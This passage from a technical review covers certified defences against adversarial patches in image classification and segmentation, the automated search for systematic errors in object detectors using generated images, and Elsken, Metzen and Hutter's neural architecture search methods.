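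Metzen and Yatsura (2021) introduced BagCert, the first of these defenses, in *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers*. Its network bases each set of votes on a small window of the image. On CIFAR-10 it produces 32 × 32 = 1,024 sets of votes, each from a window of 7 × 7 pixels. A patch of 5 × 5 pixels overlaps at most 11 × 11 = 121 of these windows. Every vote is either 0 or 1, so an attacker can't outweigh the other votes with one very large score. In the worst case, all 121 affected windows vote against the right class and for a rival. If the right class leads every rival by more than 121 votes among the remaining 903 windows, for every possible position of the affected block, the patch cannot change the classification.

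BagCert classified 86% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly and certified 60% against such patches. Checking all 10,000 test images took 43 seconds on one graphics card, compared with 788 seconds for a comparable earlier defence. On ImageNet, with a patch covering 2% of the image, it certified only 22.9% of images.

### Demasked Smoothing

Semantic segmentation is harder to protect, because the model must label every pixel, including the hidden ones. BagCert also needs a special network and special training. Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation*, avoided both problems with Demasked Smoothing, which works with any existing segmentation model. As far as they knew, it was the first certified patch defence for this task. It has four steps:

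1. Make several copies of the image and hide different parts of each.
2. Fill in the hidden parts with an inpainting model, which guesses missing content from what is visible.
3. Run the segmentation model on each completed copy.
4. For each pixel, take the class with the most votes.

The method divides the image into vertical columns as wide as the largest patch it must withstand, then masks different columns in each copy of the image. With five masks, for example, the first copy shows columns 1, 6, 11 and so on, the second shows columns 2, 7, 12 and so on, and the other three continue the pattern. A patch can touch at most two neighbouring columns, so it is visible in at most two copies. The other three hide it completely and are therefore identical to what they would be without the patch.

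Suppose all five copies label a pixel "road". The attacker can change two of the votes, but three remain and "road" still wins. A vote of four to one is not enough, because the attacker could change two of the four and win by three to two. In general, if a patch can affect T copies, the proof needs at least 2T + 1 copies. The proof holds even if the inpainting is poor, but the copies then agree less often and fewer pixels get a certificate.

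This is certified recovery, in which the right label survives the attack. Each copy shows only about a fifth of the image, so the segmentation is much worse. Certified detection gives a weaker guarantee but degrades the segmentation less. Each mask hides just one column, and the masks are placed so that at least one fully covers the patch, wherever it is. The system keeps the model's normal output and raises an alert at any pixel where a masked copy disagrees with it. If every copy of the clean image agrees on "road" and a patch changes the output to "wall", the copy with the patch hidden still gives "road", so the attacker cannot change the label without triggering an alert.

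Yatsura and colleagues tested both versions on ADE20K, a collection of everyday scenes with 150 classes. These are the results for one model, BEiT-B:

| | Recovery, patch of 0.5% | Detection, patch of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels certified and correct | 46% | 63% |
| Mean IoU on clean images (53.1% undefended) | 24.9% | 53.1% |
| False alerts on correctly labelled pixels | none | 20% |
| Time for 2,000 images on five graphics cards | 1.2 hours | 2 hours |

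The paper's summary reports certifying 46% and 63% of "pixel predictions". These percentages count only pixels that are both certified and correctly labelled, though the phrase could also include certified mistakes. The proof guarantees only that an attack cannot change a label, so if all five copies wrongly call a pavement "road", that mistake is certified too.

These figures also make the methods look better than they are, because large surfaces fill most of a picture. Averaged over all classes, recovery certified the correct label for only 13% of a class's pixels and detection for 33%. For large classes such as road, building and sky, the shares were 41% and 57%. A patch can completely cover a small or distant object, such as a pedestrian far away, and no method could then recover it.

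Recovery halves the mean IoU, which is a large loss of accuracy. The running time also works out at two to four seconds per image with five graphics cards, which is far too slow for a moving car. Detection seems more practical, although a car that receives alerts on a fifth of its correctly classified pixels in normal traffic would soon have to ignore them.

With recovery, a unanimous vote also certifies a pixel in an image that may already contain a patch. At least three of the five copies don't show the patch, so the clean image would have produced the same winner. Detection can't guarantee this because its proof also needs the clean image. The 46% applies to clean images, and an attacker may make unanimous votes rarer. To guarantee a share of certified pixels under attack, the team had to allow for two patches, which requires nine masks. They tried this only with tiny patches of 0.1% and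 certified 42% of pixels. The title of *MRCert* (2026) describes the same aim of certifying images that already contain a patch, after a system is in use.

### Certified robustness in 2025 and 2026

Interval bound propagation, a cruder method, has since replaced the 2018 approach in training. It records only the lowest and highest possible value of each unit. For the ReLU with inputs from −1 to 3, it allows any output from 0 to 3, whatever the input. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) report in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* that training on tighter linear bounds consistently gives worse networks, apparently because these bounds make the optimisation harder. The leading methods combine interval bounds with adversarial training. Their own version also trains the network to imitate an adversarially trained one, and it achieved the best certified accuracy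 for ReLU networks on several benchmarks. Relaxations of the 2018 kind remain useful for checking a network after training.

*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) acknowledges that a different family, Lipschitz networks, leads at the larger bound of 8/255 on CIFAR-10. These networks have a built-in limit on how fast the output can change as the input changes. Extra training images from a generative model help them, but *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) cites a measurement in which each doubling of the training data added only about 5% to certified accuracy. The same review reports that the best uncertified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 74%, achieved after training on 300 million generated images.

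These proofs now extend to large models. In 2019 Kolter co-authored a method called randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image. It works on ImageNet but makes each prediction far slower. *LipNeXt* (2026) scales Lipschitz networks to a billion parameters and to ImageNet. Its bound limits the total size of the change (the square root of the summed squares), not the change to each value. Under the larger of its two bounds, 1, an attacker who spreads the change evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image can move each value by less than one step out of 255.

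Much of the field still works with small images. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) uses images of 32 × 32 and 64 × 64 pixels, in line with earlier work. One of the test networks in *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) has 166,406 parameters, the same number as the small MNIST network of 2018.

Patch certification for classifiers has improved faster. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) reports that PatchCleanser, which also works by masking, classifies 83.9% of clean ImageNet images correctly and certifies 62.1% against a square patch covering 2% of the image. The certified share is nearly three times BagCert's. *CertMask* (2025) reports higher accuracy than earlier certified defences, with less computation. For detection, *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning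 Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extends certificates to images whose masked copies receive different predictions, which older methods had to leave out.

### How well the bounds describe real attacks

Critics can fairly object that real attackers don't keep to a small ε or an agreed patch size. Kolter and Metzen's own papers from 2017 and 2018 concede much of this, and both end by calling for better descriptions of attacks than simple limits on pixel changes. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, add that practitioners lack clear criteria for judging certification schemes, and that the word "guaranteed" may lead users to expect too much. The false cascade certificates, which stood for four years, illustrate that danger.

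The objection is strongest against small ε. The best 2018 network could be certified on about half of CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, and an attacker with a printed sticker has no reason to keep changes that small. The method's dual bound also works for other sets of allowed changes if they can be described mathematically, but it is hard to describe everything that dirt, glare or a sticker can do to an image.

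Patch certificates model a real threat more closely, because they cover any printed content in any position. They also cover every patch up to a maximum size, but somebody has to choose that maximum in advance, and CertMask leaves unknown patch sizes to future work. Metzen and Yatsura pointed out in 2021 that attackers need not use squares, and that wide, low patches made a rival defence based on columns almost useless. Demasked Smoothing nevertheless works best with columns, so a long banner would require much wider columns.

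A further problem for a car is that a patch fills more of the picture as the car approaches. A poster that fills 0.5% of the picture fills 2% at half the distance. Yatsura and colleagues found that detection held up well for patches of up to 5%, but recovery got steadily worse as they raised the size to 2%. They warn that recovery may not be good enough against large patches.

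## Searching for detector errors and for network architectures

A certificate covers the changes an attacker may make to an image, but camera software can also fail without an attack because the scene is unusual. In 2023 and 2024 Metzen, Hein and the doctoral researcher Valentyn Boreiko published methods that search for such scenes automatically. Metzen, Hutter and Thomas Elsken had begun searching automatically for better network designs in 2017. Both searches involve far too many candidates to try them all.

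### Combinations that test sets miss

A systematic error is a failure that recurs on a describable group of inputs, such as orange minivans seen from behind in snow. Ordinary test sets miss most such groups because there are so many possible combinations of features. Five types of car, 11 colours, six backgrounds and 19 viewing angles give 6,270 combinations for a single car. A detector could fail every time on one of these combinations with hardly any effect on its average score.

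In *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*, Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023), including Boreiko but not Hein, used a text-to-image model to generate images of rare subgroups. They described minivans by viewpoint, size, colour, weather and background, and tested 1,230 of the 18,720 possible descriptions, which covered every combination of values for any three attributes. When the description was a small orange minivan seen from behind in front of a snowy forest, the classifier ViT-B/16 labelled 300 of 1,000 images as snowplows. Changing only one attribute of an ordinary minivan did not mislead it. Snowplows are often orange and often stand in snow, and the plough is not visible from behind.

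### Building a street scene in steps

Text prompts give poor control over an object's pose in generated images. In *Identifying Systematic Errors in Object Detectors with the SCROD Pipeline*, Boreiko, Hein and Metzen (2023) prompted the image generator Stable Diffusion for a blue sports car rotated by 50 degrees. The angles were inconsistent and mostly wrong, and in one picture the colours of the car and the background were mixed up. A driving simulator would place the car exactly, but someone has to build its 3D models by hand.

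SCROD, short for "Segment Control Rotate Outpaint Detect", contains no simulator. It gets similar control by using a different image model for each property of the scene:

1. Meta's Segment Anything Model cuts a car out of an ordinary side-view photograph.
2. An edge detector turns the car into a line drawing. ControlNet, which makes Stable Diffusion follow such a drawing, then produces a new car with the same outline in any chosen colour.
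3. Zero-1-to-3, a model that predicts what an object looks like from another side, rotates the car to a chosen angle. Another model sharpens the result.
4. The program shrinks the car and moves it to the desired position, which takes no AI model.
5. The program adds a plain background, or an image model paints a scene around the car from a short description.
6. The object detector under test looks for the car.

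Making one picture takes roughly 50 seconds on a single A100 graphics card. The fifth step needed a specially trained model because the standard one tended to extend the car beyond its outline. If a detector then reported a bus, it might have been correct.

The team tested five detectors on cars against plain backgrounds, with 16 random variations of each car. The table gives the share of images in which each detector failed to recognise the car. An angle of 0° is the side view.

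| Car and background | YOLOv5n | FCOS | RetinaNet | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv5x6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black sports car, −90°, blue | 98% | 90% | 96% | 94% | 83% |
| Sports car, −50°, grey, shrunk 6 times | 70% | 50% | 4% | 100% | 0% |
| Yellow sports car, 0°, grey, shrunk 2 times | 94% | 31% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Pink smart car, −90°, shrunk 2 times | 100% | 100% | 55% | 19% | 38% |
| Sedan, 0°, blue, shrunk 6 times | 100% | 8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
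| Average over all combinations | 59% | 30% | 17% | 27% | 7% |

The wrong answers included aeroplanes, kites and, once, a giraffe. In the second row, Faster R-CNN reported an aeroplane every time.

Similar errors appeared in painted scenes. FCOS mistook a purple SUV on a foggy beach for a bus in all 16 versions, whereas Faster R-CNN made no mistakes. When the team shrank the picture less, FCOS recognised the car in 13 of 16. It also mistook a purple coupé on a foggy street for a suitcase in all 16 versions at −80°, but got every one right at −70°. Errors that occur under such narrow conditions are hard to find with a handful of test photographs.

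### Several cars on one road

SCROD places one car at the centre of the picture, and its painted backgrounds can put that car on top of trees or in the sea. Boreiko, Hein and Metzen addressed both problems with BEV2EGO (*Identification of Fine-grained Systematic Errors via Controlled Scene Generation*, 2024). The user or a random generator places cars on an overhead map of a crossroads. The program then works out each car's position and size as seen by a camera on the road.

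It also has to correct the angle, because the camera's view of a car depends on the car's position as well as its rotation. A car turned by 45° appears at 45° when it is straight ahead, but may appear at 90° if it is far enough to the right. SCROD did not need this correction because its car was always in the middle. Finally, an image model generates the surroundings, using a mask that marks the road so that the cars stay on it.

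The team generated 1,200 two-car scenes, each in nine versions, and tested ten detectors on them. For each version, they recorded the detector's confidence that it had found a car, counting only boxes whose IoU with the true box was at least 0.5. A scene's error score is 1 minus the median confidence over its nine versions, so a median of 0.9 gives 10%. The table compares the error scores of five detectors with their average precision (higher is better) on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs.

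| Detector | Average precision on COCO | Error score, two cars | Error score, three cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 46.7 | 11.2% | 16.1% |
| RT-DETR-l | 52.4 | 17.6% | 23.4% |
| YOLOv5x6 | 54.1 | 31.5% | 31.7% |
| YOLOv8n | 36.6 | 43.2% | 41.7% |
| YOLOv5n | 27.5 | 49.5% | 53.1% |

YOLOv5x6 was the best of the five detectors on COCO but only third here. Boreiko and colleagues conclude that buyers of a detector should not rely on average scores alone. That advice is sensible, but the ranking is less certain because the score uses confidence directly, and confidence values may not be on the same scale across detectors of different designs. A detector that found every car but assigned low confidence to each would still score badly.

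Black sports cars were the hardest combination of type and colour, with an average score of 39.8% over the ten detectors, against 18.0% for blue sedans. The detectors also made errors on partly hidden cars. YOLOv5n gave a blue car behind a red one a 32% probability of being a car, and this fell to 0% when the red car covered slightly more of it. Faster R-CNN misclassified a black sports car behind a green SUV as a boat, but recognised the sports car when it was another colour.

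### Whether the image generator is to blame

A detector might fail on a generated picture because the picture is odd, yet have no trouble with the same scene on a real road. Boreiko and colleagues replied in 2023 that the errors were specific to particular detectors. If Faster R-CNN recognises the purple SUV every time, the picture must contain something that looks like a car. This is a good argument for that picture, but it doesn't show that FCOS would fail on a photograph, because FCOS may be more sensitive to small flaws that the generator leaves.

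The argument also fails for the first row of the SCROD table. The team chose the rows to show errors specific to one detector, yet all five detectors failed on the black sports car in at least 83% of images. The image generator is a plausible cause, because a search that picks the worst results from thousands of combinations tends to collect bad pictures along with real detector weaknesses. However, YOLOv5x6's average error was only 7%, which suggests that most of the pictures were good enough.

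In the rare-subgroup study, Metzen and colleagues also built 20 classifiers with a known weakness, such as red vans in a forest, and checked whether their search ranked that combination as the worst of 100. It nearly always did when they used 16 or more images per combination. They also found 16 real photographs that matched the orange minivan in the snow, and the classifiers labelled six to eight of them as snowplows.

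The photographs are the best evidence that this error exists outside generated images. They also show that the generated images give a poor estimate of how often it happens. The classifier ConvNeXt-B made the mistake on only 1% of the generated images but on six of the 16 photographs. The sample is tiny and the researchers selected it partly by hand, so neither figure is a very reliable error rate.

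For the 2024 paper, the team cut two cars out of real photographs and slid one in front of the other, producing 600 pictures with six backgrounds. They compared the detectors' scores on these pictures with their scores on generated side views at the same degrees of overlap. The average rank correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores have the same order, was 0.91 for five detectors but only 0.66 for all ten. This supports the findings about partly hidden cars reasonably well. The comparison did not cover colour, weather or viewing angle, and the pictures made from real photographs were collages.

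Metzen and colleagues acknowledge that only a reliable judge, such as a person looking at the images, can rule out false alarms. These methods are therefore best used to produce a list of suspected errors, which a manufacturer can check by photographing real cars. Better image generators should shorten the list, but newer ones are not necessarily better. In the test with known weaknesses, version 1.5 of Stable Diffusion greatly outperformed two later versions, apparently because it followed the descriptions more closely.

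### What an architecture search consists of

The architecture of a network is its structure: how many layers it has, what each layer computes and how they connect. Neural architecture search chooses this structure automatically. White, Safari and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Architecture Search: Insights from 1000 Papers*, whose co-authors include Elsken and Hutter, define the task as finding the architecture a that minimises

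L_val(w*(a), a), where w*(a) minimises L_train(w, a)

L_train is the loss on the training images, and L_val is the loss on separate validation images. Finding w*(a), the best weights for architecture a, is difficult because it requires training a whole network to judge one candidate.

The survey by Elsken and colleagues divides the methods into three parts. The search space is the set of architectures the method can find. The search strategy determines which to try next. Performance estimation predicts how good a candidate will be, preferably without training it fully. A narrow search space makes the search easier but limits it to networks much like those people have already designed.

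The main obstacle when the three began was the amount of computation required. According to the survey, the 2017 work that made the subject popular used 800 graphics cards for three to four weeks.

### Inheriting weights from a parent

*Simple And Efficient Architecture Search for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Elsken, Metzen and Hutter, 2017) introduced a method that reduces the computation needed for architecture search by not training each candidate from scratch. The method starts with a small trained network and makes several altered copies, called children. Each child gets five random changes, which can add a layer, widen a layer or add a connection that skips layers. The method briefly trains the children and the parent, keeps whichever network does best on the validation images, and repeats the process. This is hill climbing, a search strategy that always moves to the best neighbour.

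The children start with their parent's weights, and the changes are designed so that each child initially gives exactly the same output as its parent. For example, a new layer computes Ax + b, where x is its input. If A starts as the identity matrix and b as zero, the layer passes x on unchanged until training adjusts A and b. When a layer becomes wider, the next layer's weights for the new units start at zero, so the units have no effect until training changes those weights.

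On CIFAR-10, five rounds with eight candidates each took 12.8 hours on one graphics card and gave an average error of 5.7%. Eight rounds took a day and lowered the error to 5.2%. The 2017 search, which used more computation, had reached 3.65%, and the best hand-designed network in the comparison had reached 2.9%.

The result looks more modest next to the paper's own baseline: networks built by random changes, with no selection, had an error of 6.5% after only 4.5 hours. Selection lowered the error by 0.8 percentage points, to 5.7%. The training schedule mattered more. When the team kept the learning rate constant during the search instead of repeatedly lowering it, the error rose to 6.8%. The later survey warns that better training may explain more of the whole field's published progress than better architectures do.

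Inherited weights could also have trapped the child networks in a poor solution. To test this, the team retrained five of the final networks from scratch. Four had error rates within half a percentage point of the original, and the fifth was worse, at 8.3% instead of 5.7%.

### Trading accuracy against size

Hill climbing returns one network, which tends to be large, but a company that uses many kinds of chip needs a choice of sizes. *Efficient Multi-objective Neural Architecture Search via Lamarckian Evolution* (Elsken, Metzen and Hutter, 2018), presented at the ICLR conference in 2019, describes LEMONADE, a method that provides this choice.

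Suppose a search has produced three networks:

| Network | Parameters | Error |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million | 6% |
| B | 4 million | 4% |
| C | 5 million | 5% |

Network B is both smaller and more accurate than network C, so there is no reason to choose C. A and B are both reasonable choices, since A is smaller and B makes fewer mistakes. They form the Pareto front, the set of networks that no other network beats on both size and accuracy.

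LEMONADE keeps the current Pareto front as its population and produces child networks from it. Counting a child's parameters takes almost no time, but measuring its error requires training. The method therefore generates many children, counts their parameters, and trains only some of them, favouring sizes for which it has few networks so far. It then computes the new front and repeats the process.

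The 2017 changes could only make a network larger, so LEMONADE adds some that shrink it, such as removing a layer or part of one. A smaller network usually can't reproduce its parent's output exactly, so the method briefly trains it to imitate the parent, and it starts out only slightly worse. The word "Lamarckian" refers to the old theory that animals pass on traits they acquire during their lives, as these networks pass on their trained weights.

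In the main experiment the team optimised five measures at once: error on CIFAR-10, error on the similar but harder CIFAR-100, number of parameters, number of calculations and running time. The search took five days on 16 graphics cards, or 80 GPU days, compared with 2,000 for NASNet, a well-known earlier search. It produced a front of about 300 networks with different trade-offs among these five measures. They matched NASNet's networks at large sizes and did better than them at very small sizes, with fewer than 100,000 parameters.

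A separate search was for small building blocks to repeat within a hand-designed network. The resulting networks had CIFAR-10 errors of 4.57% with 0.5 million parameters, 3.69% with 1.1 million, 3.05% with 4.7 million and 2.58% with 13.1 million. NASNet was both smaller and more accurate than the third of these, with 3.3 million parameters and an error of 2.65%. On ImageNet, one of the blocks gave an error of 28.3%, compared with 26% for NASNet. LEMONADE's advantage was more the range of network sizes it produced with fairly little computation than its accuracy at any one size.

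### Learning from a few examples

*Meta-Learning of Neural Architectures for Few-Shot Learning* (Elsken, Staffler and colleagues, 2019) addresses tasks with only one or five training images per class. Its method, MetaNAS, trains on many small tasks to learn an architecture and starting weights that it can quickly adapt to a new task.

To adjust an architecture by gradient descent, MetaNAS begins with a mixture of possible operations at each connection. Operation o has the share

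exp(αₒ/τ) / Σ exp(αₖ/τ)

where training adjusts the α values and the sum runs over all the operations k. An earlier method, DARTS, deleted the weaker operations abruptly at the end, which in one reported case cut accuracy from 88% to 56%. MetaNAS lowers τ gradually instead. With two operations whose α values are 1 and 0, the stronger has a share of 73% at τ = 1 and over 99.99% at τ = 0.1. The weights have time to adapt, and little is lost when the weaker operation finally goes.

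Given one example image from each of five classes, MetaNAS classified 54.9% of images correctly on MiniImagenet, a standard test, compared with 50.5% for an earlier architecture search and 48.2% for a hand-designed network. It took about a week on one GPU, while the earlier search took about 100 GPU days. The method usually produced one of a few designs, so adapting the architecture to each task seems to have mattered less than the idea suggests. The best result, 63.1%, came from enlarging the most common design and using it for every task.

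### Little connection to robustness

Architecture search was largely separate from Metzen's work on robustness. Its purpose was to design networks for varied hardware with fewer resources, and none of the three methods had robustness as a goal. The survey by Elsken and colleagues mentions the search for attack-resistant architectures in a single sentence about future directions. The team could in principle have added robustness to LEMONADE as a sixth objective, but it would then have had to attack every network it trained.

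The closest link to the perception work is a 2022 survey of architecture search for dense prediction, the family of tasks that includes semantic segmentation. Metzen, Brox and Hutter were among its co-authors. According to the 2019 survey, popular search spaces were designed for classifying whole images and did not carry over easily to dense prediction.

The field grew quickly. White and colleagues counted more than 1,000 new papers in two years and found that researchers had extended the methods to speech recognition, weather prediction and language models. By 2026 Metzen and Hutter had both moved on to other subjects.
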